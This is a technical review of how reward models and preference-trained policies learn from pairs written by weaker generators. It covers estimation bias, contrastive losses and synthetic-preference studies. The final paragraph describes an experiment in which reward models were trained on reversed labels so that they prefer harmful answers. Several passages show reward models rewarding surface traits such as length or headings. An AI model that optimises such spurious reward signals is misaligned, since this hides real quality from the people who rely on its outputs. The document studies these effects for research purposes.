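log Ẑ = log Z + (Ẑ − Z)/Z − (Ẑ − Z)²/(2ξ²), for some ξ between Z and Ẑ

The middle term averages zero because Ẑ is unbiased. In the last term, ξ is at least a, and (Ẑ − Z)² averages σ²/N.

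The bound therefore halves whenever N doubles, but it can be very loose. With β = 0.2, the weights in the experiments lie between 1 and 148, so a is 1 and σ² can be as high as about 5,400. At the usual N of 24, the worst-case bound is 113, although log Z(x) can't exceed 5. In the example with the professor's email, the bound for 100 weak samples is about 16, but the true bias is 0.013.

The bias can still be large for hard problems. Suppose the reference policy solves a problem 1% of the time and its wrong answers all earn zero. Then log Z(x) is 0.91, but 79% of sets of 24 answers contain no correct one and give an estimate of 0. The estimate averages 0.44 over all possible sets. In Cheng and colleagues' method, an estimate that is too low raises the target probability of every answer to that problem, including the wrong ones.

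In Cheng and colleagues' experiments with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, raising N from 8 to 32 increased average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks from 42.4% to 45.3%. When reference answers and later policy answers were limited to a combined 40 per problem, using 24 reference answers gave the best result, though the update schedule also changed in that comparison. Cheng and colleagues draw the reference answers without top-p sampling because it excludes the least likely tokens at each step, which can add further bias.

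Ma and Collins proved that a reward model trained with the ranking objective can avoid the bias even with one negative. In *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove a related result that helps explain why. If the observed output is a draw from the model, including it in the sum makes the estimated gradient of log Z(x) unbiased for any number of negatives. This condition holds at the correct solution, where the model's distribution matches the data.

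### Why easy negatives teach little

With the scores above, comparing the good reply with the grossly wrong one gives a pairwise gradient of only 0.04 times its maximum, and the weak generator supplies this pair 70% of the time. Averaged over all samples, the gradient raising the good reply's score is 0.08 with the weak generator and 0.24 with the strong policy. The gradient lowering the subtly wrong reply's score is smaller with the weak generator by a factor of 4.8, which is that reply's importance weight.

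The binary objective has a similar weakness. Yu, Zhang and colleagues, in *"Noisier" Noise Contrastive Estimation is (Almost) Maximum Likelihood*, show that its gradient is the maximum likelihood gradient with each output's contribution multiplied by

1 / (1 + model's probability / generator's probability)

These factors are 0.29, 0.17 and 0.97 for the three replies. The smallest applies to the mistake that the strong policy makes often and the weak generator rarely makes.

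When the distributions are far apart, a finite sample may not contain enough information to estimate the density ratio. Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020) found in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* that a classifier's estimates usually become unreliable above a KL divergence of about 20 nats. The classifier can tell the two sources apart almost perfectly and still estimate the ratio poorly.

The paper's simplest demonstration uses two bell curves, one a million times narrower than the other, and a classifier with one adjustable parameter. The correct value of that parameter gives the exact ratio of the two curves, and a grid search finds the lowest loss, so neither the model nor the search can cause an error. With 10,000 samples from each curve, the loss is still lowest far from the correct value. Almost no sample from the wide curve lands near the narrow one's peak, so the data don't show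 how rare such samples are. The KL divergence is only about 13 nats, so 20 nats isn't a safe limit for every problem. Over the range tested, the sample size had to grow exponentially to reduce the error linearly.

The KL divergence between human text and even a fairly good base model can grow large within a short passage. Bakhtin and colleagues' energy function lowered their base model's perplexity from 17.57 to about 14.6, which implies a divergence of at least 0.18 nats per token. At that rate, the total would pass 20 nats after about 110 tokens.

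*Analyzing and Improving the Optimization Landscape of Noise-Contrastive Estimation* (Liu, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2021) proves that unlimited data doesn't solve the problem. Its example uses two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means a distance R apart, so the KL divergence is R²/2. If the model starts out equal to the noise distribution, the binary loss starts at log 2, or 0.69. The lowest possible loss is between half and twice exp(−R²/8), which is about 0.000004 when the KL divergence is 50 nats.

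Most of the loss therefore disappears while the model is still far from the correct parameters, and the loss surface around those parameters is almost flat. Liu and colleagues show that gradient descent with standard step sizes needs exponentially many steps to cross this flat region. Newton's method, which also uses the curvature of the loss, has the same problem. The proof uses exact expected losses, so the difficulty comes from the optimisation and not from sampling noise.

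### Making the comparison harder

Liu and colleagues propose normalising the gradient so that it has the same length at every step. For the two bell curves, this reduces the number of steps from exponential to polynomial. They also replace the logarithmic loss with an exponential one and prove a polynomial bound for a broader class of distributions, the exponential families. Neither change adds information to a small sample, so in the example with the narrow and wide curves, a better optimiser would only find the wrong minimum faster.

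Rhodes and colleagues instead divide the gap into smaller ones, using a series of distributions that lead from p to q:

p/q = (p/p₁) · (p₁/p₂) · … · (pₘ₋₁/q)

They train a classifier to estimate each ratio on the right and multiply the estimates. With three intermediate distributions, the same 10,000 samples were enough to recover the ratio between the narrow and wide curves almost exactly.

For discrete data, Rhodes and colleagues build the intermediate examples by joining parts of one example to parts of another. This could work badly for replies, since half of a polite email followed by half of a curt one is easy to distinguish from both. Samples from successive checkpoints would be more natural, but each checkpoint would still need to be close to the next.

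Yu and colleagues keep the original samples and multiply the noise term in the binary objective by a number M. The factor on each output becomes M / (M + r), where r is the model's probability for that output divided by the generator's. With M = 100, the factors for the three replies are 0.98, 0.95 and almost 1, so the gradient is close to that of maximum likelihood.

Increasing M adds sampling noise. The squared bias falls in proportion to 1/M², but with n samples the variance can grow in proportion to M²/n. The recommended M is therefore no larger than a small multiple of √n. The experiments were mainly on images, anomaly detection and black-box optimisation. The method doesn't carry over directly to the pairwise loss, where multiplying the negative's exponentiated score by M only requires the winner to lead by an extra log M. The method also can't reveal a mistake that is missing from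 the samples.

### Contrastive divergence

Another approach is to search for negatives that the current model scores highly. A Markov chain does this by repeatedly changing an output, with each change depending only on the current version. If the changes follow suitable rules, the chain eventually produces outputs with the probabilities the model assigns them, but this can take a very long time. Contrastive divergence, which Geoffrey Hinton introduced in 2002, starts the chain from a training example and stops after a few changes, often just one. This takes much less computation but may never reach high-scoring mistakes far from the training data.

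Chen and colleagues apply this idea to DPO. They show that the DPO loss has the form of a sampled estimate of maximum likelihood, with the partition function estimated from only the winning and losing outputs. Their method, MC-PO, starts with several possible losers for each prompt. At each training step, it computes their implicit rewards under the current policy and picks one with probability proportional to its exponentiated reward.

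Suppose the weak generator writes one subtly wrong reply with an exponentiated score of 48 and four grossly wrong ones with scores of 2 each, as before. A random choice picks the subtly wrong reply 20% of the time, while choosing in proportion to these scores picks it 86% of the time. But five samples from the weak generator include a subtly wrong reply only 41% of the time, so MC-PO has none to choose in the other 59% of cases. MC-PO also doesn't divide by the generator's probability, so it samples from the candidate distribution reweighted by the reward.

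Chen and colleagues compared MC-PO with DPO using a random loser. The table shows percentage win rates against GPT-4's answers, as judged by another language model. The ranges are standard deviations over three runs.

| Starting model | Benchmark | DPO, random loser | MC-PO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B-SFT | AlpacaEval 2 | 25.1 ± 6.8 | 30.9 ± 0.9 |
| Mistral-7B-SFT | Arena-Hard | 42.0 ± 11.9 | 52.8 ± 2.0 |
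| Llama-3.1-8B-SFT | AlpacaEval 2 | 33.7 ± 2.5 | 35.8 ± 0.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-SFT | Arena-Hard | 60.3 ± 2.1 | 63.8 ± 0.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | AlpacaEval 2 | 64.2 ± 1.0 | 66.9 ± 0.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Arena-Hard | 75.9 ± 0.8 | 76.7 ± 0.2 |

MC-PO did better in every row, but DPO's results varied so much between runs that some of the differences are uncertain. For the first two models, the candidates came from a dataset of ranked answers from several language models. The third model wrote its own candidates, and Chen and colleagues attribute its smaller gains to a lack of variety among them.

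The other MC-PO experiments give clearer evidence that the choice of loser matters. Always picking the candidate with the lowest implicit reward as the loser gave poor and unstable results. Increasing the number of losers per prompt from one to three raised MC-PO's Arena-Hard win rate for Llama-3.1-8B-SFT from 63.8% to 66.2%, while the same increase with randomly chosen losers added only about a point. Training DPO on every available pair took four times as long and reached 59.6%. MC-PO adds about 30% to DPO's training time.

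A negative can resemble the preferred answer without being useful. Chen and colleagues created negatives by swapping two tokens in the preferred answer. A model trained with DPO on these negatives alone won 3.2% of Arena-Hard comparisons. When the swapped text was one of several candidates, choosing the negative at random gave a win rate of 50.5%, and MC-PO gave 58.1%.

### Candidate lists in machine translation

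Translation researchers compared many of these choices before reward models became common. In *Classical Structured Prediction Losses for Sequence to Sequence Learning*, Edunov, Ott and colleagues (2017) trained neural networks to translate German into English by scoring several complete translations of each sentence. They measured quality with BLEU, which counts the word sequences that a translation shares with a human one and runs from 0 to 100.

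Candidates from beam search worked better than random samples at every list size tested. Random samples are less biased in theory, but the translator also used beam search to produce its final output, so its most probable mistakes were the ones training had to correct. A language model that samples its replies can make a wider range of mistakes.

Edunov and colleagues also tested whether candidates generated once before training work as well as candidates regenerated throughout it. Ordinary token-by-token training reached 32.21 BLEU. Training on fixed lists reached 32.44, and generating a new list each time the network saw a sentence reached 32.85. The fixed lists gave about a third of the improvement, but training with them ran 26 times as fast. Edunov and colleagues suggest that a network may learn to separate fixed candidates after a single update and then have little left to learn from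 them.

The candidate lists excluded the human translation because including it could destabilise training. When it was included, the network learned to give low probability to nearly everything while keeping the human translation slightly more probable than the rest, which also ruined the candidates it generated next. Losses that needed a target used the candidate with the highest BLEU score instead. Source-labelled pairs with human winners carry a similar risk when the policy supplies the scores, as in DPO, because the gap between winner and loser can widen without the winner's probability rising.

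The number of candidates in the loss made little difference. A loss that compared the target with only the highest-scoring candidate reached 32.55, and one that compared it with all 16 reached 32.59. Finding the highest-scoring candidate still required generating the whole list.

### Why free text rarely has a lattice

A lattice would solve much of the coverage problem if trainers could build one for ordinary replies. But merging two partial replies is exact only if every continuation has the same effect on both scores. *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015) notes that merging works for models with a limited set of discrete states. Recurrent networks represent all the preceding text with continuous values, so two different histories almost never lead to the same state. Without merging, the search can keep only a few candidates.

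Wynands and colleagues merged histories, even though doing so removes the guarantee that a lattice underestimates Z(x). Merged histories share one set of predictions, so the sum can be too high or too low.

For a recogniser with unlimited context, the average squared difference between the next-token probabilities before and after a merge was 0.195 when one matching token was enough for a merge. Requiring twelve matching tokens reduced this to 0.018, but the search then covered only 14 transcriptions on average, compared with 8 in an ordinary list.

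Reward models make merging even harder. Two emails to the professor may both end with "Could I send it on Friday?", but one may begin with an apology and the other with an insult. Even if the policy gave that ending the same probability in both, the reward model would have to score each email in full. A trainer can list every output when there are only a few, as with multiple-choice answers, but for free text the practical options are short lists and samples.

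| Approximation | Coverage | Cost | Direction of error | Missing outputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lattice or N-best list | High-scoring outputs, from a handful in a list to millions in a lattice | A search for each input; a lattice also needs a score that splits into parts | Z(x) and log Z(x) always too low if the scores are exact | They get no direct push until the trainer rebuilds the set |
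| Samples from the current model | Any output, in proportion to its current probability | New samples as the model changes | Random error, but the gradient of log Z(x) is right on average if every sample gets an equal push | They appear more often if their probability rises |
| Weak samples, uncorrected | Mostly the weak generator's own mistakes | Low, and the samples are reusable | The estimate converges to a different sum, in which q multiplies every term | Mistakes that the weak generator rarely makes get too little push, however often the policy makes them |
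| Weak samples with importance weights | The same outputs, with corrected weights | The generator's probability for each output, and about exp(KL) samples | Right on average for Z(x), too low on average for log Z(x) | The estimate is usually too low, then jumps when a rare output with a large weight appears |

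## How are weaker generators used to build training pairs for reward models?

One way to get many pairs without anyone reading the answers is to have several models answer the same prompts, then rank the answers by how good each model usually is. The ranking will sometimes be wrong. Kim, Bae and colleagues (2023) built a reward model this way in *Aligning Large Language Models through Synthetic Feedback*. Later researchers have changed where the winning and losing answers come from and what they train on the pairs.

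### Ranking answers by model size and prompt

Kim and colleagues wanted to train an assistant, ALMoST, without collecting human preferences or copying a commercial model. They started from LLaMA, a family of language models trained to continue text but not to answer requests. To make these models act as assistants, they put a few example conversations before each prompt. They assumed that answers improve with larger models, more examples, and better examples.

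The table lists the five generators from assumed best to assumed worst. The last column shows how often GPT-4 preferred each generator's answers to those of Alpaca-7B, an assistant trained on outputs from OpenAI's InstructGPT. GPT-4 compared the answers to each of 80 questions twice, once in each order, so the maximum is 160.

| Assumed rank | Parameters | Example conversations | Wins out of 160 |
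| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 30 billion | 3, improved | 77 |
| 2 | 30 billion | 5, standard | 39 |
| 3 | 13 billion | 3, standard | 17 |
| 4 | 7 billion | 3, standard | 12 |
| 5 | 7 billion | 1, standard | 12 |

The researchers wrote the improved examples themselves, with longer answers that follow the request more closely. With these examples, the 7-billion-parameter model won 52 times, more than the 30-billion-parameter model did with the standard examples, so the prompt mattered more than a fourfold difference in size. The bottom two generators did equally well, which suggests that a label based on their order is little better than chance.

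Each generator answered 10,000 prompts. Five answers to a prompt can form ten pairs, so there were up to 100,000 pairs to choose from. The final training set had 13,687 pairs.

### Removing false negatives

A false negative is an answer labeled as the loser even though it is at least as good as the winner. For example, the smallest model might write a sensible email while the largest one stops after half a sentence. Kim and colleagues found that false negatives made reward-model training unstable, so they used two filters.

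The heuristic filter discards answers with phrases such as "I don't know" and then checks the winner's length. It keeps a pair if the winner is longer than the loser, or longer than

M − S/2

where M is the mean length of the answers to that prompt, in characters, and S is their standard deviation. Suppose the five emails have 400, 300, 200, 150 and 50 characters. The cutoff is then about 160. A winner with 200 characters passes even if the loser has 300, but a winner with 150 passes only against the shortest email. The filter removes very short winners, which are often failed generations, without requiring every winner to be the longer answer.

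For the other filter, Kim and colleagues trained a separate reward model on about 20,000 pairs of answers from the question-and-answer network StackExchange. They kept a pair only if this model scored the assumed winner higher. The final labels therefore depend partly on the content of the answers, unlike labels based only on each answer's source.

They tested the resulting reward model on part of Anthropic's human preference data. The next table shows the percentage of the time each method picked the answer that people had preferred.

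| Method or training data | Pairs | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always pick the longer answer | – | 59.4 |
| Ranked answers, without the heuristic filter | – | 55.5 |
| Ranked answers, without the StackExchange filter | – | 63.3 |
| StackExchange pairs alone | 25,057 | 63.7 |
| Ranked answers, both filters | 13,687 | 65.2 |
| Human-judged pairs, one-turn conversations | 11,738 | 65.2 |
| Human-judged pairs, all conversations | 43,835 | 71.8 |

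With both filters, the ranked answers were as useful as a similar number of human judgements. Much of this came from the filters. Without the heuristic filter, the reward model did worse than a rule that always picks the longer answer. The StackExchange data alone came within 1.5 points of the best ranked set.

Kim and colleagues argue that their filter prevents a length bias, since the reward model beats the length rule by 5.8 points. But a model could rely heavily on length and still beat that rule by also using other clues.

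The reward model also helped to train the assistant. For each prompt, the 30-billion-parameter model with the improved examples wrote four answers, and the reward model chose the best one. A 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on about 20,000 conversations made this way beat Alpaca-7B in 54.3% of GPT-4's comparisons. Without the reward model's selection, the win rate was about 14 points lower, at 40.0%. Also replacing the improved examples with the standard ones lowered it by another 25 points, to 15.0%.

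After ALMoST was trained by reinforcement learning with the same reward model, human evaluators preferred it to Alpaca-7B 55.0% of the time and to Dolly-v2, which was trained on human-written answers, about 58.5% of the time. Against Vicuna, which was trained on ChatGPT conversations, it won 25% of comparisons and tied another 25%.

### Scoring with two existing models

If a trained reward model ends up with the log-ratio of two models' probabilities, a developer who has both models can compute the ratio directly. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *CDR*, do this with the score

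r(x,y) = log strong(y|x) − log weak(y|x)

A reward model can be trained on pairs in which the strong model's answer is the winner and the weak model's answer is the loser. Experiments with this score also show how well such a reward model would predict preferences if it fitted its training data perfectly.

Xu and colleagues took ten Llama models and eleven Mistral models, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and compared 221 pairings within the two families. For each pairing, they measured the gap between the models' Arena-Hard scores and tested the log-ratio on RewardBench, a collection of prompts that each come with a better and a worse answer. Accuracy was about 50%, no better than guessing, when the gap was near zero, and it rose as the gap grew.

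Part of this trend probably comes from the choice of pairs. The number 221 equals 10² + 11², so the set probably includes every pair of models in both orders and each model paired with itself. A model paired with itself gives every answer a score of zero. Swapping the two models in a pair reverses every ranking, so 70% accuracy becomes 30%. A better test is whether accuracy still rises among pairs with the stronger model in the numerator. Xu and colleagues found that it generally did, and that nearly any preference-tuned model gave a useful score when they divided by a base or fine-tuned model without preference training.

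They also examined models from three successive rounds of DPO. In theory, the ratio between a model and the one from the previous round recovers the reward learned in that round. But ratios to the original base or fine-tuned model predicted preferences better. One likely reason is that the log-ratio across several rounds is the sum of the log-ratios for each round, so it combines what the model learned in all of them.

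The weakest model isn't always the best denominator for the ratio, though. With one set of three Mistral models, dividing the preference-tuned model by the fine-tuned one gave 77.2% accuracy. Dividing by the weaker base model instead lowered overall accuracy to about 72% and accuracy on safety questions from 82.4% to 62.8%. The base model differs from the preference-tuned one in many ways that have little to do with preferences, and the ratio also reflects those differences.

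Giving both models instructions and examples suited to the type of question raised overall accuracy from 77.2% to 82.6%. The best trained reward model based on Mistral-7B reached 80.4%. However, Xu and colleagues wrote the instructions specifically for RewardBench's categories, which gives their method an advantage on that benchmark.

They then used the log-ratio to label new training pairs. Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote 32 answers to each prompt. The highest-scoring answer became the winner, and a random one from the rest became the loser. They trained the same model on these pairs with SimPO, a DPO-like method that doesn't need a reference policy. The model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 22.9% to 39.9% when the ratio came from the preference-tuned and fine-tuned Mistral models, but only to 23.3% when it came from the fine-tuned and base models. Neither model in the second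 pair had been trained on preferences, so most of the useful signal in the first pair seems to have come from existing preference judgements.

### When both answers are weak

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) suggest in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that the winning answer in a pair only needs to be better than the losing one, though most developers try to make it as good as possible. They started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an 8-billion-parameter model already trained to follow instructions. In the original Tülu 3 recipe, strong models answer about 271,000 prompts, and GPT-4o scores the answers for roughly $10,000.

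Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but replaced the responses. In their best version, Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct generates every chosen response and the 1.5B model from the same family generates every rejected one, with no judging or filtering of the pairs. The table shows average scores on 11 benchmarks after DPO training.

| Source of winners | Source of losers | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
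| No preference training | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.2 1B | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 63.4 |
| Original data, best answer according to GPT-4o | Original data, a lower-scoring answer | 63.0 |

The best weak pairs beat the original preference data by 0.4 points on average, even though the model that wrote their winning responses averaged only 57.5. Nearly all of this lead comes from AlpacaEval 2, where the weak pairs were 3.3 points ahead. The averages on the other ten benchmarks are almost identical. This suggests that the weak pairs matched the original data, which is how Geng and colleagues describe the result. They found the same with another starting model, OLMo-2-7B-SFT, which reached 55.0 with the weak pairs and 54.8 with its original preference data.

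False negatives did little harm here. GPT-4o's judgments matched the size-based labels for 80.5% of the pairs, and training on GPT-4o's labels instead gave an average of 62.9. Kim and colleagues had needed filters, but their generators were less reliable, and they were training a separate reward model rather than tuning a policy.

### How a policy can overtake both generators

Under ideal conditions, DPO on source-labelled pairs produces the same policy as reinforcement learning with a density-ratio reward. Both multiply the reference policy's probabilities by (winner source/loser source)^(1/β) and rescale them to add up to one, so the resulting policy doesn't have to match the model that writes the winners.

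In the example with the professor's email, the strong policy writes the good reply 50% of the time, the subtly wrong one 48% and the grossly wrong one 2%. The weak generator, which supplies the losers, writes them 20%, 10% and 70% of the time. If the winners come from a mediocre model with rates of 40%, 12% and 48%, optimizing the strong policy against the resulting reward with β = 1 raises its share of good replies to 63%, even though the mediocre model's share is only 40%.

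But if the mediocre model improves on the weak generator mostly by replacing gross mistakes with subtle ones, with shares of 25%, 35% and 40%, training would cut the strong policy's good replies to 27% and raise its subtly wrong ones to 73%. This would happen even though the mediocre model is still better than the weak generator.

Geng and colleagues prove for a simpler case that such harm should be rare. A student and two teachers are linear classifiers that answer yes or no, and training pushes the student towards the better teacher's answers and away from the worse teacher's. Each classifier's accuracy depends on the cosine between its parameters and the correct ones. Call the cosine α₀ for the student, α₁ for the better teacher and α₂ for the worse one. The student can improve if

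(α₁ − α₂) · (1 − α₀²) > α₀ · overlap

The overlap measures how closely the direction of the difference between the teachers' errors matches that of the student's own errors. With cosines of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3, the left side is 0.072, so the overlap must be below 0.09. If the errors are unrelated and there are 1,000 parameters, the overlap is typically about 0.02 in size, so the student nearly always improves, provided training stops in time. Language models trained on similar text may well make related errors, in which case improvement is less certain.

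### How large the difference should be

Geng and colleagues also paired each of the seven sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, with every other size to make 21 datasets. The larger model's answer was always the preferred one. GPT-4o scored a sample of each model's answers from 1 to 5, and the researchers compared the average score gap in each dataset with the benchmark results of the policy trained on it.

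Results improved as the gap grew to about 0.55 points and then levelled off. The winners' quality mattered less once it matched that of the policy being trained. The two datasets that paired winners from the 72-billion-parameter model with losers from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model made the policy worse. During training on these datasets, the policy became less likely to produce either the winners or the losers. Geng and colleagues suspect that because both kinds of answer were much better than the policy's own, training taught it to avoid good behaviour.

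Another experiment used pairs in which the policy's own answers were preferred. The policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, answered 50,000 prompts, and a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family wrote the rejected answers. DPO on these pairs raised the policy's average on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 64.3, while training with the labels reversed lowered it to 63.2. The improvement is small, but none of the preferred answers were better than what the policy could already write.

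Such training can also overshoot. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct averaged 5.9 bold section headings per answer before training. After DPO on pairs in which an answer with three headings beat one with two, it averaged 81.1 and turned nearly every word into a heading. None of the pairs showed an answer losing because it had too many headings. Ordinary fine-tuning on the winning answers alone lowered the average from 5.9 to 4.4.

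### What this says about separate reward models

Geng and colleagues trained a policy with DPO rather than a separate reward model. DPO and reward model training use the same loss, so their results show that pairs from two weak models can contain a useful signal, even when many labels are disputed. The researchers did not test whether a separate reward model trained on those pairs would rank a strong policy's answers correctly.

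DPO adjusts the policy's probabilities on a fixed set of answer pairs. A separate reward model has to score new answers during reinforcement learning, while the policy shifts towards whatever scores highest. If a reward model learned that more headings are always better, reinforcement learning would train the policy to add more of them. Benchmark scores after DPO can't show how well a reward model would score answers as the policy changes in this way.

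The log-ratio experiments of Xu and colleagues are closer to a test of a reward model, because they measured how accurately the score ranked answers from other sources. But they used the score only to label a fixed set of answers before training.

### Learning to tell policies apart

The size-based recipes depend on knowing which generator is better. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called POLAR, whose first stage doesn't require this. The reward model first learns to tell whether two answers came from the same model, and it is later trained on human rankings to learn which differences matter.

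For each text prompt, a program picks two models at random. Model A writes two continuations, a₁ and a₂, and model B writes one, b. The reward model receives a₁ as a reference answer and scores each of the other two against it. The loss is

L = −log σ( r(x, a₁, a₂) − r(x, a₁, b) )

Either model may be the stronger one, so b is a negative only because a different model wrote it. The pool contained 53 base models, 53 chat models and 78 intermediate checkpoints of one base model. The largest reward model, with 7 billion parameters, was trained on 3.6 trillion tokens of these models' output.

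Sampling settings affected how useful the pairs were. At a low temperature, which makes a model choose its most likely tokens more often, the outputs didn't differ enough. A high temperature distorted each model's characteristic behaviour. Dou and colleagues settled on a temperature of 1 and excluded some of the least likely tokens.

In the second stage, people ranked three answers to each of about 150,000 prompts. The best answer became the reference, and the reward model learned to score the second-best answer above the worst. Human rankings therefore determine which answer in each pair is better, although the score still depends on a comparison with the reference answer.

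POLAR's 7-billion-parameter version picked the answer people preferred 81.0% of the time on science and technology questions and 85.5% on creative writing. The best existing reward models in the comparison reached 54.8% and 57.9%. However, POLAR received the top-ranked answer as a reference in every test and, unlike the other reward models, had been trained to use one. Dou and colleagues also tried adding the reference to the other models' prompts and kept the better result.

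The ablation shows how much each part contributed. The first two result columns give average preference accuracy in percent, and the last two give the average benchmark score of InternLM3-8B-Instruct after reinforcement learning with each reward model. The model scored 56.5 before reinforcement learning.

| Training of the reward model | Accuracy, 1.8B | Accuracy, 7B | Policy score, 1.8B | Policy score, 7B |
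| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both stages, with reference answer | 74.0 | 76.3 | 62.6 | 63.2 |
| Human rankings only, with reference answer | 72.6 | 76.5 | 59.5 | 60.8 |
| Human rankings only, no reference answer | 63.3 | 70.8 | 57.6 | 59.7 |

The reference answer accounts for most of the gain in preference accuracy. Learning to tell models apart added 1.4 points for the smaller reward model and nothing for the larger one. It helped more in reinforcement learning, where it raised the policy's score by 3.1 and 2.4 points. After the first stage alone, the smaller reward model had an accuracy of 66.3%. Recognising the source of an answer therefore helps predict preferences, but training on human rankings improves accuracy considerably.

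Strong models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote the reference answer the policy needed for every training prompt. Fine-tuning the same policy directly on these answers left its average almost unchanged, at 56.4, so the improvement didn't come simply from copying them.

A reference answer can also make the score depend on wording. When Dou and colleagues asked for the number of r's in "strawberry", a short correct answer worded differently from the reference scored −1.3. A correct answer that spelled out the word and counted the letters scored −6.5, which is closer to the wrong answer's −9.5 than to the short answer's −1.3.

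Dou and colleagues also trained five smaller models, with 50 million to 1 billion parameters, to see how the first-stage loss changes with size. It closely followed

L = 0.9 · N^(−0.0425)

where N is the number of parameters. Ten times as many parameters lowered the loss by about 9%, and ten times as much computation lowered it by about 8%. This measures how well the models recognise a common source. It doesn't measure how well they predict preferences, and the table shows that the two can come apart.

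The first training stage of the 7-billion-parameter model used 912 GPUs for 175 hours, and the second used 16 for about half an hour.

### Wrong answers from the model itself

In mathematics, a program can check whether an answer is wrong, so there is no need to assume that a weaker model's answer is worse. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) uses such checks to train a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution. It samples wrong answers from the model, or makes them by editing when the model keeps answering correctly. These wrong answers are only final answers, such as "15" in place of "12", not complete solutions.

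The method doesn't put these wrong answers into ordinary reward-model pairs. It uses them to label the steps of existing solutions. A step's reward is the change in the correct answer's log-probability when the model receives that step, minus the average change for the wrong answers:

reward = [ log p(correct | problem, step) − log p(correct | problem) ] − average of [ log p(wrong | problem, step) − log p(wrong | problem) ]

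Suppose a step doubles the correct answer's probability from 0.2 to 0.4. If it also doubles the wrong answer's probability from 0.1 to 0.2, its reward is zero. If it instead halves the wrong answer's probability, its reward is 2 log 2, or about 1.39.

An 8-billion-parameter model labelled the steps of 80,000 solutions in this way, and a 4-billion-parameter process reward model was trained to predict the labels. The usual method is to complete the solution several times from each step and count how often the final answer is right. Compared with running eight completions per step, the new method took 16% as long and generated 2% as many tokens.

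Using the wrong answers made the process reward model much more accurate. With both terms in the formula, the model scored a random correct step above a random incorrect one 76.5% of the time. This fell to 72.5% with only the wrong-answer term and to 41.9%, worse than chance, with only the correct-answer term. When the model chose among eight solutions to competition problems, accuracy was 50.4% with both terms and about 41% with either term alone.

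The experiments used the process reward model only to evaluate and select solutions, not for reinforcement learning, and did not include wrong answers from a weaker generator. The derivation treats the wrong answers as ordinary samples from the model, but one prompt in the appendix gives the model the correct answer and asks for plausible wrong ones, which would follow a different distribution.

*Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) compares different kinds of wrong solutions more directly. After reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, each policy is trained with DPO, using its own correct solutions as winners. In one version, the losers are the policy's own wrong solutions. In another, they come from a 7-billion-parameter model trained to write plausible but incorrect reasoning. This generator is weaker only in the sense that its answers are deliberately wrong, and it supplies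 negatives for all three policies. The paper's subtitle gives its conclusion, that language models "learn better from plausible reasoning".

Sampling negatives from the policy can still fail when the winners come from a different source. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, a caption scorer trained this way learned to tell human authors from models. It was right on only 36% of the judged pairs in a benchmark. When it chose among several new captions, it also picked those with more invented details in every setting tested. The method therefore uses edited copies of the human captions as losers, so that both answers in a pair have nearly the same style and length. A program made 22,000 such pairs in ten seconds on a single processor.

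## Does the reward model learn quality or only recognise the weaker generator?

The two outputs in a source-labelled pair differ in quality, but also in every other trait that separates their sources, such as length, format and word choice. The pairwise loss has no term for quality, so it raises the score of any trait that helps predict which source wrote an output.

Suppose that each email to the professor has two traits, which occur independently. It is either polite or curt, and it either contains an uncommon word or doesn't. Skilled writers are polite 90% of the time and use an uncommon word 99% of the time. For the small model, the rates are 30% and 1%. Because the traits are independent, the density ratio is a product with one factor per trait, and the ideal reward is a sum:

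- politeness adds log(0.9/0.3) − log(0.1/0.7) = 3.04
- an uncommon word adds log(0.99/0.01) − log(0.01/0.99) = 9.19

A curt email with an uncommon word therefore scores 6.15 higher than a polite one in plain language. The reward model has learned something about politeness, but it gives vocabulary more weight because vocabulary better predicts which generator wrote the email.

### When recognising the source is enough

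A reward model that only recognises the source can still be useful, because the stronger source usually writes the better output. The writers' emails are polite 90% of the time and the small model's 30%, so in pairs with one email from each, the writers' email is the only polite one in 63% of pairs (0.9 × 0.7) and the small model's in 3% (0.1 × 0.3). A score that favours the writers' vocabulary and measures nothing else would therefore pick the polite email in about 95% of the pairs where just one is polite.

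The same correlation appears in real sources, though less clearly. GPT-4o's judgments matched most of Geng and colleagues' size-based labels, and POLAR predicted human preferences better than chance after only its first training stage.

The correlation helps much less when a single policy writes all the outputs, as happens when a developer uses the reward model to improve that policy. If uncommon words are unrelated to politeness in the policy's emails, a score based on vocabulary picks the more polite of two emails only half the time. Testing on more source-labelled pairs wouldn't reveal the problem, because that score would classify 99% of them correctly.

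The test that separates the two explanations uses pairs from the same source that differ in quality, such as two emails from one policy, compared by a person. Pairs from different sources can add evidence if someone has judged their quality.

| Test pair | A pure quality score | A pure source detector |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same source, one output better | Prefers the better output | Guesses |
| Different sources, equal quality | Guesses | Prefers the stronger source |
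| Different sources, better output from the weaker one | Prefers the better output | Prefers the worse output |

The caption scorer was right on only 36% of judged pairs. That test was close to the one in the first row because models had written both captions in each pair.

*Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) includes a test designed to rule out one generator's style as the explanation. The researchers trained reward models to prefer harmful answers, using 1,000 pairs with reversed labels. They then tested the models on 799 new pairs in which Claude Opus 4.8 wrote both answers, so the models couldn't identify the harmful answer by recognising its author. The reward models preferred the harmful answers more often than language models fine-tuned on the same 1,000 pairs did. However, a model may write in a different style when it gives harmful advice, so some stylistic clues may remain.

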